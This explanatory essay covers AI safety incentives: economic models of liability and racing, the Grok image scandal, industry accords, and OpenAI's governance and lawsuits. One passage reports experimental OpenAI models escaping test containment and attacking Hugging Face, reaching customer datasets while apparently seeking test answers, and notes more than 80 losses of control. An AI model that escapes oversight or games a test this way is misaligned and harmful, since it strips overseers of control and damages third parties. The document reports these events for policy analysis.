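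Fines raise *b*, the cost of accidents to firms. When *β* is 1, doubling *b* increases *k_m* by 41%, and so does a subsidy that halves the price of safety data. Fines reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI, while subsidies cost public money. None of these policies reduces safety in Tsoy's model, although a very strict standard could drive the developer out of the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which makes different assumptions about costs, a weak rule could lower safety.

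Tsoy assumes identical firms, perfect enforcement and an AI that does not let one firm drive out the rest. The model covers everyday errors such as bad advice or toxic language and explicitly leaves out catastrophes. It has one developer, and an extension with several developers changes the fees but not the spending on safety. A developer gains nothing by releasing an AI model first in any of these versions.

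### When the developers race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build a transformative AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster and *1 − e* if a rival's succeeds, so *e* measures how much worse a rival's success is for a team than its own.

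Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε/μ*, and beating a rival is worth *se*. The cut also adds *ε/n* to the chance that the team causes a disaster, since it wins one race in *n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s = μ/(en)*. If that value is above 1, the team chooses complete safety. Adding more teams reduces safety, because each team expects to win less often and so has less to lose from winning recklessly.

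The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to teams that mind a rival's success as much as a disaster (*e* = 1).

| Weight of capability (*μ*) | Teams | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

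Knowledge of capability is dangerous here because a team that learns it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. However, when capability matters a lot and teams know only their own, adding teams can lower the risk, as in the last two rows, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when teams are less hostile and capability matters little.

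The result on knowledge has not held up as well as the one on numbers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes later work by Emery-Xu and colleagues, who found that revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a fiercely competitive race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

There is also a little evidence from experiments with people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but they found no difference between 60% and 90%. In an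 exploratory analysis of 338 people, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and generally when they were behind. This fits the idea of a race, but an exploratory analysis of a short game is weak evidence of how a company's board would behave.

### Where the two models part

In Tsoy's model, the competitors are the developer's customers, which sell holidays and pay for the chatbot's mistakes themselves. In Armstrong's model, the developers compete with each other. A disaster would hurt them along with everyone else, but they still cut corners because a team that hates losing enough is as willing to risk disaster as to let a rival win. The two models cover different competitors and different accidents, so both can be right about the same company. A developer that sells to banks may carefully train its model to avoid errors that banks would notice,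 yet rush its tests for dangers that no bank would pay for.

| | The buyer suffers the harm | Outsiders suffer the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Customer firms compete | Bad booking advice: agencies pay for a safer model | Fake reviews: a marketing agency has little reason to pay for a model that refuses to write them |
| Developers race | A coding tool that deletes files: buyers may leave, but the first developer may already have the contract | Help with malware: neither sales nor the race rewards caution |

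The top left of this table covers a large and growing business in which the market probably does make models a good deal safer. Tsoy's model does not apply to the bottom right, which contains most of the harms that worry safety researchers.

### Should safety work itself be for-profit?

Some people want to bring more safety work into the market by building companies that sell it. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Carol and a co-author from Manifund, a funding platform, argue that founders who want AI to go well should not start a non-profit by default. A company can raise money from investors and hears from customers within days, while a charity may wait 3 to 12 months between rounds of donations. Donations can also vanish. The FTX Future Fund collapsed in 2022, after granting about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months.

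Carol estimates that tax-deductible donations make a non-profit 59% richer, other things being equal, but thinks an extra 10% chance of growing tenfold is worth much more. That chance would make an organisation 90% larger on average, which beats the tax break, but nine in ten founders would give up the tax break without getting the extra growth.

A grantmaker who replied to the essay agreed that founders should consider starting companies but thought the essay neglected the drawbacks, including boards whose incentives pull them away from doing the most good. The grantmaker also expected donors to have much more money soon, which could make this an unusually good time to found an ambitious non-profit. Carol doubted that more money would help if grantmakers are slow because they fear funding harmful or weak projects.

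The essay's most useful point is that its own case has a limit, because companies earn money only from benefits they can withhold from people who do not pay. A company can charge for a tool that catches a travel chatbot's errors, but research that makes a catastrophe less likely benefits everyone, whether or not they pay, so it still needs donors or governments to fund it.

Other advocates of commercial safety go further, arguing that companies rarely improve safety for ethical reasons and instead respond to lawsuits, fines, departing staff and nervous investors. If the law made unsafe AI expensive enough, they say, companies would buy protection, much as costly data breaches created the market for cybersecurity firms such as CrowdStrike. Critics reply that customers usually pay for what helps them now, and that founders can justify one small compromise after another. The claim about lawsuits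 and fines fits what happened at Character.AI.

### The Grok images

xAI's chatbot Grok is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress people in photographs, and it published the results. *The New York Times* counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 1.8 million of them sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of them showing children. Users had been doing the same thing on a smaller scale since May 2025.

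xAI at first answered reporters with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies". On January 9, 2026, it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which critics described as charging for abuse. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. On January 14 California's attorney general announced another. The same day, X said it had put in place technical measures to stop Grok editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for paying users as well. In early February, Reuters reporters could still get sexualised images of people from Grok, even after telling it that the subjects had not consented.

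The episode supports the claim that legal pressure changes how companies behave. xAI gave way before any regulator had fined it, so the threat seems to have been enough, although public anger was growing at the same time. The pressure also came late, and for months xAI did not supply a safer product. No customer had a reason to demand one, since most of the victims were not paying xAI and the users who made the images had got what they asked for.

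### How much could slow a race?

Outside pressure of this kind can correct a visible harm after it happens. Catastrophic risks need measures that work beforehand, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares several. In its model, three developers divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research into more capable AI. Faster capability research improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves everyone less time to learn how to make AI safe.

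A developer in the race accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least *Nr + κ(N − 1)π*, where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), *κ* is how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning (0.075), and *π* is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain (one half). With three developers, the threshold is about 8.3%. If one rule set the pace for all of them, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough.

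| Situation | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three developers race | 75% |
| One slows to the pace of the common rule, and the others respond | 57% |
| All raise safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power but still race | 54% |
| All may be slowed by a common rule, but by no more than 12 months | 47% |
| Each counts all the danger its own research adds but still competes for the prize | 33% |
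| A common rule sets everyone's pace | 6% |

The 75% is an input to the model, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. Comparing the policies is more informative than any single figure, but the comparison also depends on the assumptions. The full common rule would also lengthen a dangerous period from 18 months to 69 and leave almost no computing power for capability research, which no company has offered to accept.

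### Liability and insurance

The fifth row comes closest to what ideal liability would do, although Gan does not model liability. A developer that had to pay for all the danger it added would slow down a lot but would still want the prize. After a real catastrophe, there might be no court to collect the money and no company left to pay it, which is an extreme form of Shavell's problem of limited assets. An insurance premium would at least charge the developer in advance, which is the appeal of the narrow mandate Trout proposed.

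For everyday harms, the total amount of liability may matter more than who bears it. Tsoy considers a regulator that moves part of the customer firms' existing liability to the developer. The developer raises its fees to cover the cost, and safety spending stays the same. Adding new liability increases safety spending if training can prevent the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mostly makes the business less profitable, reducing the incentive to invest in it.

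### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term that, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, here refers to AI in general. The accord asks each company for four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity
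- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls a "nonbinding accord". The companies are to hire external auditors by December 31. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

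Because all six companies made the same commitments, hiring an auditor puts none of them at much of a disadvantage to the others. An auditor may also find faults that a company's own staff have missed or kept quiet about. But the companies choose and pay their auditors, so auditors who want to keep their contracts have a reason to be lenient. The accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish what the auditors find.

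It also leaves each company free to go as fast as it likes. According to Gan's third row, even if audits pushed every developer to put five times as much computing power into safety, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. Developers would respond by racing harder, which would cancel part of the benefit. Gan did not model the audits themselves, so the figure can't be used to predict how well they will work. But it suggests that an audit without the power to delay a release addresses only part of the problem.

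### Agreeing on a limit

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would slow down if other developers did, although Amodei added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*).

Gan's results explain why the companies want an agreement and why it might fail. A developer that slows down alone achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that the same pace would bring if all three adopted it. Yet once all three have agreed to slow down, each gains by secretly speeding up again. In Gan's model, however, developers choose one speed for the whole period, so they cannot punish a rival for cheating.

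In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms can observe each other. Each keeps advancing as long as another step would, if its rival stood still, raise its profits by a larger percentage than the risk of disaster it adds. Beyond that point, a firm prefers to stop if its rival will stop too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes further, because a firm that stops knows that the other will follow. If they detect a stop too slowly, or have too little trust that the other is rational enough to stop, both may race until disaster strikes. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse for a while, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped.

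The models reach different conclusions about openness partly because competitors learn different things in each. In Armstrong's race, teams learn who is ahead, which gives both the leader and the laggards reasons to take risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has stopped, which gives them a reason to stop too. An agreement would therefore benefit most from inspections of large training runs and of how much computing power goes into research. However, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm can never restart after stopping, while a real developer could resume training within days.

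Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. Gan argues for treating agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. A legal limit would avoid some of this difficulty and also bind American developers that had not signed an agreement. It would not bind developers in China, and fear of falling behind them would be the strongest argument against it.

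## OpenAI: a non-profit in control of a for-profit company

OpenAI's founders chose a legal form in which nobody would profit from unsafe decisions. They meant this to restrain the organisation from inside, whereas agreements and laws restrain a developer from outside. OpenAI has since changed that form twice, in 2019 and 2025, both times to raise more money. A charity has formally controlled the organisation throughout. Its board used that control to dismiss the chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within five days.

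### The charity of 2015

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI as a non-profit research laboratory in December 2015, when Google and other large companies were hiring many of the best AI researchers. They wanted it to work for humanity as a whole, without needing to earn a financial return. A non-profit has no shareholders who could make money from releasing a dangerous system early or vote out directors who held one back.

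This worked well enough while OpenAI mainly published research, but it brought in little money. The founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations. Altman told employees in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025) that the founders had not considered products or a business model, let alone computing that would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

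### The capped-profit company of 2019

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money and give employees a financial stake. The non-profit's board managed the subsidiary. OpenAI put its mission ahead of profit in the subsidiary's terms and advised investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation".

OpenAI also capped what each investor could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, later investors had lower limits, and the non-profit would get everything beyond those limits. OpenAI designed the cap for a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The owner of such a system might earn a sizeable part of the world's income, and the cap would send most of that to the non-profit. Investors who had reached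 their limit would also gain nothing more from rushing.

Below the cap, investors had ordinary incentives, and very few investments return 100 times the original sum. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025, which would multiply it by more than six in a decade. The cap therefore mostly determined who would get the money if OpenAI succeeded enormously. The charity's board was responsible for slowing the company down before then, if necessary.

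The new structure raised money. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. By then, ChatGPT had turned OpenAI into a large consumer business.

### November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the charity's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They had full legal power to do this. Microsoft had no seat on the board and received almost no warning. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day. By Monday Microsoft had offered both men jobs and was ready to hire anyone who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed a letter threatening to leave. On Tuesday night the directors agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four who had voted against him left the board.

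The directors legally controlled OpenAI, but they could not make its researchers stay, and the models ran on Microsoft's computers. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, which already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, the charity would have controlled very little. Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed without Altman.

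The episode was more complicated than a contest between safety and profit. The directors explained so little that many employees may have signed simply because they thought the decision unfair or badly handled. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Two of the departed directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, argued more broadly in The Economist that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. The events do not prove them right about safety, but they show that a board with every formal power over a company can still be unable to use the most important one, the power to dismiss the chief executive.

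### The plan to separate the charity from the company

Investors who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could reportedly ask for it back if the company did not restructure within two years. That December, OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself. The charity would own shares in the corporation and fund work in health care, education and science.

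The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object, because they supervise charities. In Delaware, the attorney general legally represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In April 2025 a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions", but it had already conceded the main point on May 5, when it announced that the charity would stay in control. It attributed that decision to talks with both attorneys general and with civic leaders.

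OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025. The charity is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is called OpenAI Group PBC. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates who had campaigned against the first plan.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
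|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The charity's board | The company's board | The company's board, subject to the charity's approval on safety |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Who appoints the company's directors | The charity | Shareholders | The charity |
| The charity's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26% and a right to more shares |
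| Does the charity govern AGI if OpenAI builds it? | Yes | No | No, apart from its powers over safety and directors |

Not For Private Gain considered the result much better than the first plan but worse than what OpenAI had before. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* agrees that the new controls are weaker than the old ones, but notes that OpenAI had a string of scandals under the old ones too.

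### What the charity gained and gave up

Whether the charity got a fair price depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors and employees held 98% of the old company and their caps added up to $1 trillion (OpenAI has never published the real total). The table ignores the right to more shares and any new shares sold later.

| Value of OpenAI | Charity's part under the caps | Charity's part at 26% |
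|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On these assumptions, the charity is better off under the new terms if OpenAI is worth less than about $1.35 trillion, and much worse off if it is worth several times that. An ordinary foundation would be sensible to accept less from an extreme success in return for more from an ordinary one. But the founders of the capped company had extreme success in mind, and in that case the public now gets less. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* summarises the argument of the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought that a fair exchange would have left the charity with more than half of the company.

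Altman justified dropping the cap by saying that it made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This is only partly convincing, because if competition keeps returns modest, investors would rarely reach the cap and would lose little by keeping it. They wanted it gone because they also value the small chance that one company captures nearly the whole market.

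The Foundation's right to more shares is a warrant, which lets it acquire them at a set price in future. The warrant pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires average growth of 16.6% a year. If the price didn't grow for one year, it would have to grow by an average of 17.9% a year over the other 14. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution. The same is true of the Foundation's 26% stake, which is worth far more and changes in value whenever the share price does.

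### Who controls OpenAI now

When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and other investors and current and former employees the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of shares, Class N, rather than from its 26% stake. These shares give it alone the right to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them at any time.

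The other shareholders cannot appoint directors, but they can remove them with two-thirds of the votes, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the others would need about nine-tenths of their combined votes, based on holdings at closing. Removal would require Microsoft's support, because the remaining shareholders held only 47%. The Foundation would choose the replacement for any director removed. This makes it hard for the other shareholders to take over the board, although the threat of removal may still make directors more attentive to them.

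Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board through its Class N shares. They want the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to make OpenAI explain such risks before it sells shares to the public, at a valuation that could reach $1 trillion. This arrangement is odd for investors, but selling some of the stake could help safety, because a Foundation with its money elsewhere would lose less money by holding back a model. But it would also have fewer votes to protect its directors.

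The two boards have mostly the same members. The Foundation has 11 directors, and nine of them, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. Those nine help decide, for the charity, whether they stay on as company directors. Even if the other two both thought the company had gone wrong, they would need four of the nine to form a majority. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance and keeps the mission and commercial success moving together. That is a fair description of the benefit when the mission and commercial success are compatible, but the charity's control matters most when they conflict.

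The Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over safety of any part of the Foundation. It reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can require changes or stop a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, is not a director of the company but may attend all meetings of its board and committees. The committee's power is easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive, which the old board exercised in 2023, because employees who would resign over a dismissal may well accept a two-month delay to one model. But outsiders cannot tell how often the committee uses its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he could not say whether it had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

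### The agreement with California

OpenAI accepted a set of conditions in return for California's promise not to object. The main ones in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) are:

- The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors for as long as it holds the Class N shares, and only its own board can give them up.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests or any other interest.
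- The company must sign a contract giving the Safety and Security Committee an effective right of approval over its safety decisions. The committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair must not be a director of the company. Within a year, a second Foundation director must also serve only the Foundation.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent of its management.
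- The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a weakening of the Class N shares or a move out of California.

Senior managers must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on the duties they owe to each organization.

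These terms go well beyond the ordinary law for public benefit corporations, which leaves enforcement to shareholders. They let a public official take OpenAI to court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Rob Bonta, the attorney general, listed commitments to prioritise safety and to stay in California among the concessions he had secured.

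The terms also have gaps. The rule against considering shareholders' interests covers safety and security but not, for example, lobbying against a safety law. The scope of the committee's powers depends partly on a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. The company's board decides which of its members are independent. The attorney general gets notice of a change of control but has no express right to veto it.

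The safety rule may also leave room for directors to consider the Foundation's finances. Suppose the committee stops a release and OpenAI's share price falls by 10%. The Foundation's shares would lose about $14 billion, based on its own year-end figures. The rule bars a director from weighing that as a loss to a shareholder. But the Foundation uses its wealth to fund research on disease and other charitable work, so a director could argue in good faith that the money is part of the mission. A judge would probably be reluctant to second-guess that argument.

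Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control "is illusory", because no one had seen it impose its values on the company. The old board tried to impose its judgment once, in 2023, but the outcome does little to weaken his argument.

### The first year on the boards

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano as its second director with no vote on the company's board. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports his view that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable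 level. Choosing someone with this view suggests that OpenAI did not want a quiet committee. The appointment also has a drawback for the public, because he agreed to withdraw from all model evaluations in his government work.

Christiano's appointment came about seven weeks before the deadline. California's condition refers to a "current" Foundation director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, while Delaware's requires only two directors who do not serve the company. Even OpenAI's critics accept that the appointment met the requirement.

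The *OpenAI Report Card*, which those critics published a year after the agreement, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for control by the charity "but not the intent", and highlighted directors' business interests. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. Altman has more than $2 billion in companies that deal with OpenAI. None of this shows that a director voted badly, but OpenAI lists both Taylor and D'Angelo as independent, and they might not qualify under a stricter test.

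The critics are less reliable on safety staff. They count four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years, but a company can dissolve a team and move its work elsewhere, so the count alone does not show that OpenAI does less safety work. They also state that the agreement requires the Foundation to staff and fund its safety committee properly. The memorandum instead requires the company to provide staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, which leaves the Foundation to ask for them. Not For Private Gain was still right to raise the issue, because a few part-time directors cannot supervise thousands of engineers without full-time help.

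### A very large charity with very small grants

At the end of 2025, the Foundation held OpenAI shares worth $140.2 billion and rights to shares worth $26.8 billion, about $167 billion in total (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). These holdings made it the largest charity in the United States by assets. That year it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it owned.

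The law requires most American private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. For the OpenAI Foundation, that would have meant more than $8 billion, but the rule does not apply because it is not a private foundation in this sense. The comparison is also harsh for 2025. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times, reports that the Foundation began that year with only about $14 million on hand. It received its new stake two months before the year ended, and shares in an unlisted company are hard to turn into cash quickly.

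The Foundation's grants have since grown substantially. It approved $1 billion in the eight months to December 2026 and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. These grants are still under 1% of its 2025 holdings. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and to technical work on making society resilient to AI, but gave no timetable.

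Some of that second programme could conflict with the Foundation's financial interests. A good AI safety grant might pay researchers to find faults in OpenAI's models, which would cost the company money if they succeeded. A grant to teach people to use ChatGPT would make the company money. The list of grantees will partly show how the Foundation handles this conflict.

### The wording of the mission

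In earlier tax filings, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The OpenAI Foundation now says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". In their report card, the critics treat this change as removing safety from the mission.

The change matters less in law than that suggests. California's agreement keeps the mission as it stands in the charity's certificate of incorporation, regardless of the wording on a tax form or website. Delaware's announcement described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. The company must also follow the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that covers long-term safety, and its certificate includes the duty to consider only the mission on safety questions. Still, OpenAI chose a shorter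 wording that omits both the word "safely" and the freedom from financial return. The claim to be free from financial return would no longer be accurate, since the company now sells ordinary shares.

### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models that were being tested for hacking ability got out of the environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and they reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been trying to find the answers to the test.

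On November 16 Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper containment or supervision, put growth ahead of safety, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents in testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has said it is isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. No court has ruled on the allegations.

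The attack showed that the committee's best-known power, stopping a release, cannot prevent harm from a model that its developer is still testing. The committee also has authority over development, so it could have required safer tests, but only if someone had told it that the existing ones were unsafe.

Bonta is suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which would apply equally to a company not controlled by a charity. He is asking for court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. That is a trivial sum for OpenAI, although courts can count violations in ways that produce much larger totals, and the court orders could matter more than the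 penalties. Having a charity in control did not prevent the lawsuit, but because the 2025 agreement provides for meetings and notices, Bonta's office was already in regular contact with OpenAI when the attack happened.

### Three dismissals and four assessors

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

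The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

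The evidence needed to tell which account is true, including what the researchers sent and what OpenAI's rules allowed, is not public. A company can have good reason to punish careless handling of secrets even if the recipient is trustworthy. But whichever account is true, employees who have just seen three safety researchers lose their jobs may decide not to report problems, and the Safety and Security Committee depends on those reports.

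About five weeks later, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) explains that each works inside the company within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

This gives outsiders information they could not get from the committee's private meetings, but the assessors cannot stop a release. The committee and the assessors would both be more useful if the assessors reported directly to the committee, which would then hear about problems from people whose jobs OpenAI does not control. The assessors would still depend on the company they examine, like the auditors under the White House Accord.

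### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, brought the most direct challenge to its restructuring. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a shared plan to keep it a non-profit and had enriched themselves at the charity's expense. He sought up to $134 billion from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, and asked the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations came with no conditions and that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Altman accused Musk, who owns a rival AI company, of trying to weaken a competitor.

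After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found on May 18, 2026, that Musk had sued after the legal deadline (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI had run a for-profit subsidiary openly since 2019, so it could argue that Musk had known enough to sue years earlier. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and said that substantial evidence supported it.

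The Decoder (2026) notes that the jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, so they never decided whether OpenAI had made Musk a binding promise or whether anyone had broken one. OpenAI won, but neither it nor Musk can claim that the jury took their side on turning a charity's research into a private business. Musk nevertheless insisted after the verdict that the only open question was when the theft had taken place.

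Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. No decision had been reported as of early December 2026. If he won there, he would most likely get a new trial on the merits rather than a judgment in his favour. The trial also brought out many of the details about directors' business interests that OpenAI's critics now cite.

### Did the mission need this much money?

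OpenAI defends all these changes by arguing that donations could never have paid for its mission. Altman wrote in 2025 that making its services widely available already required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. As part of the recapitalisation, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025). That is about 1,900 times the donations OpenAI received as a charity. All charitable giving in the United States came to about $593 billion in 2024. If OpenAI had to build the most advanced models itself, it had to raise money from investors.

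OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, which it could pursue without being first to build AGI. Its Charter even commits it to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to AGI first. Both attorneys general made the company adopt the Charter, but this promise is not in the company's certificate, so it may not be legally binding. A smaller OpenAI could have tested other companies' models and published safety research on a charity's budget. Altman would presumably reply that such an organisation has little influence over how AGI turns out. That is a serious argument because frontier developers set many of the industry's practices, but any competitor in a race could make it.

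OpenAI's need for capital explains why it sold shares, and probably why it dropped the cap, since investors who can choose among AI companies can insist on ordinary terms. It explains less well why the same nine people sit on both boards, because investors had no obvious need for that.

Raising so much money has also put new pressure on OpenAI to earn it back. The company now sells subscriptions, business services and advertising in ChatGPT. EconoTimes reports that its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, no higher than two months earlier, and that its results for the quarter were nearly 20% below its own projections. If the Safety and Security Committee wanted to hold back a major model this winter, it would have to do so while the company was missing its targets and preparing to go public.

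## Anthropic: a public benefit corporation with a trust

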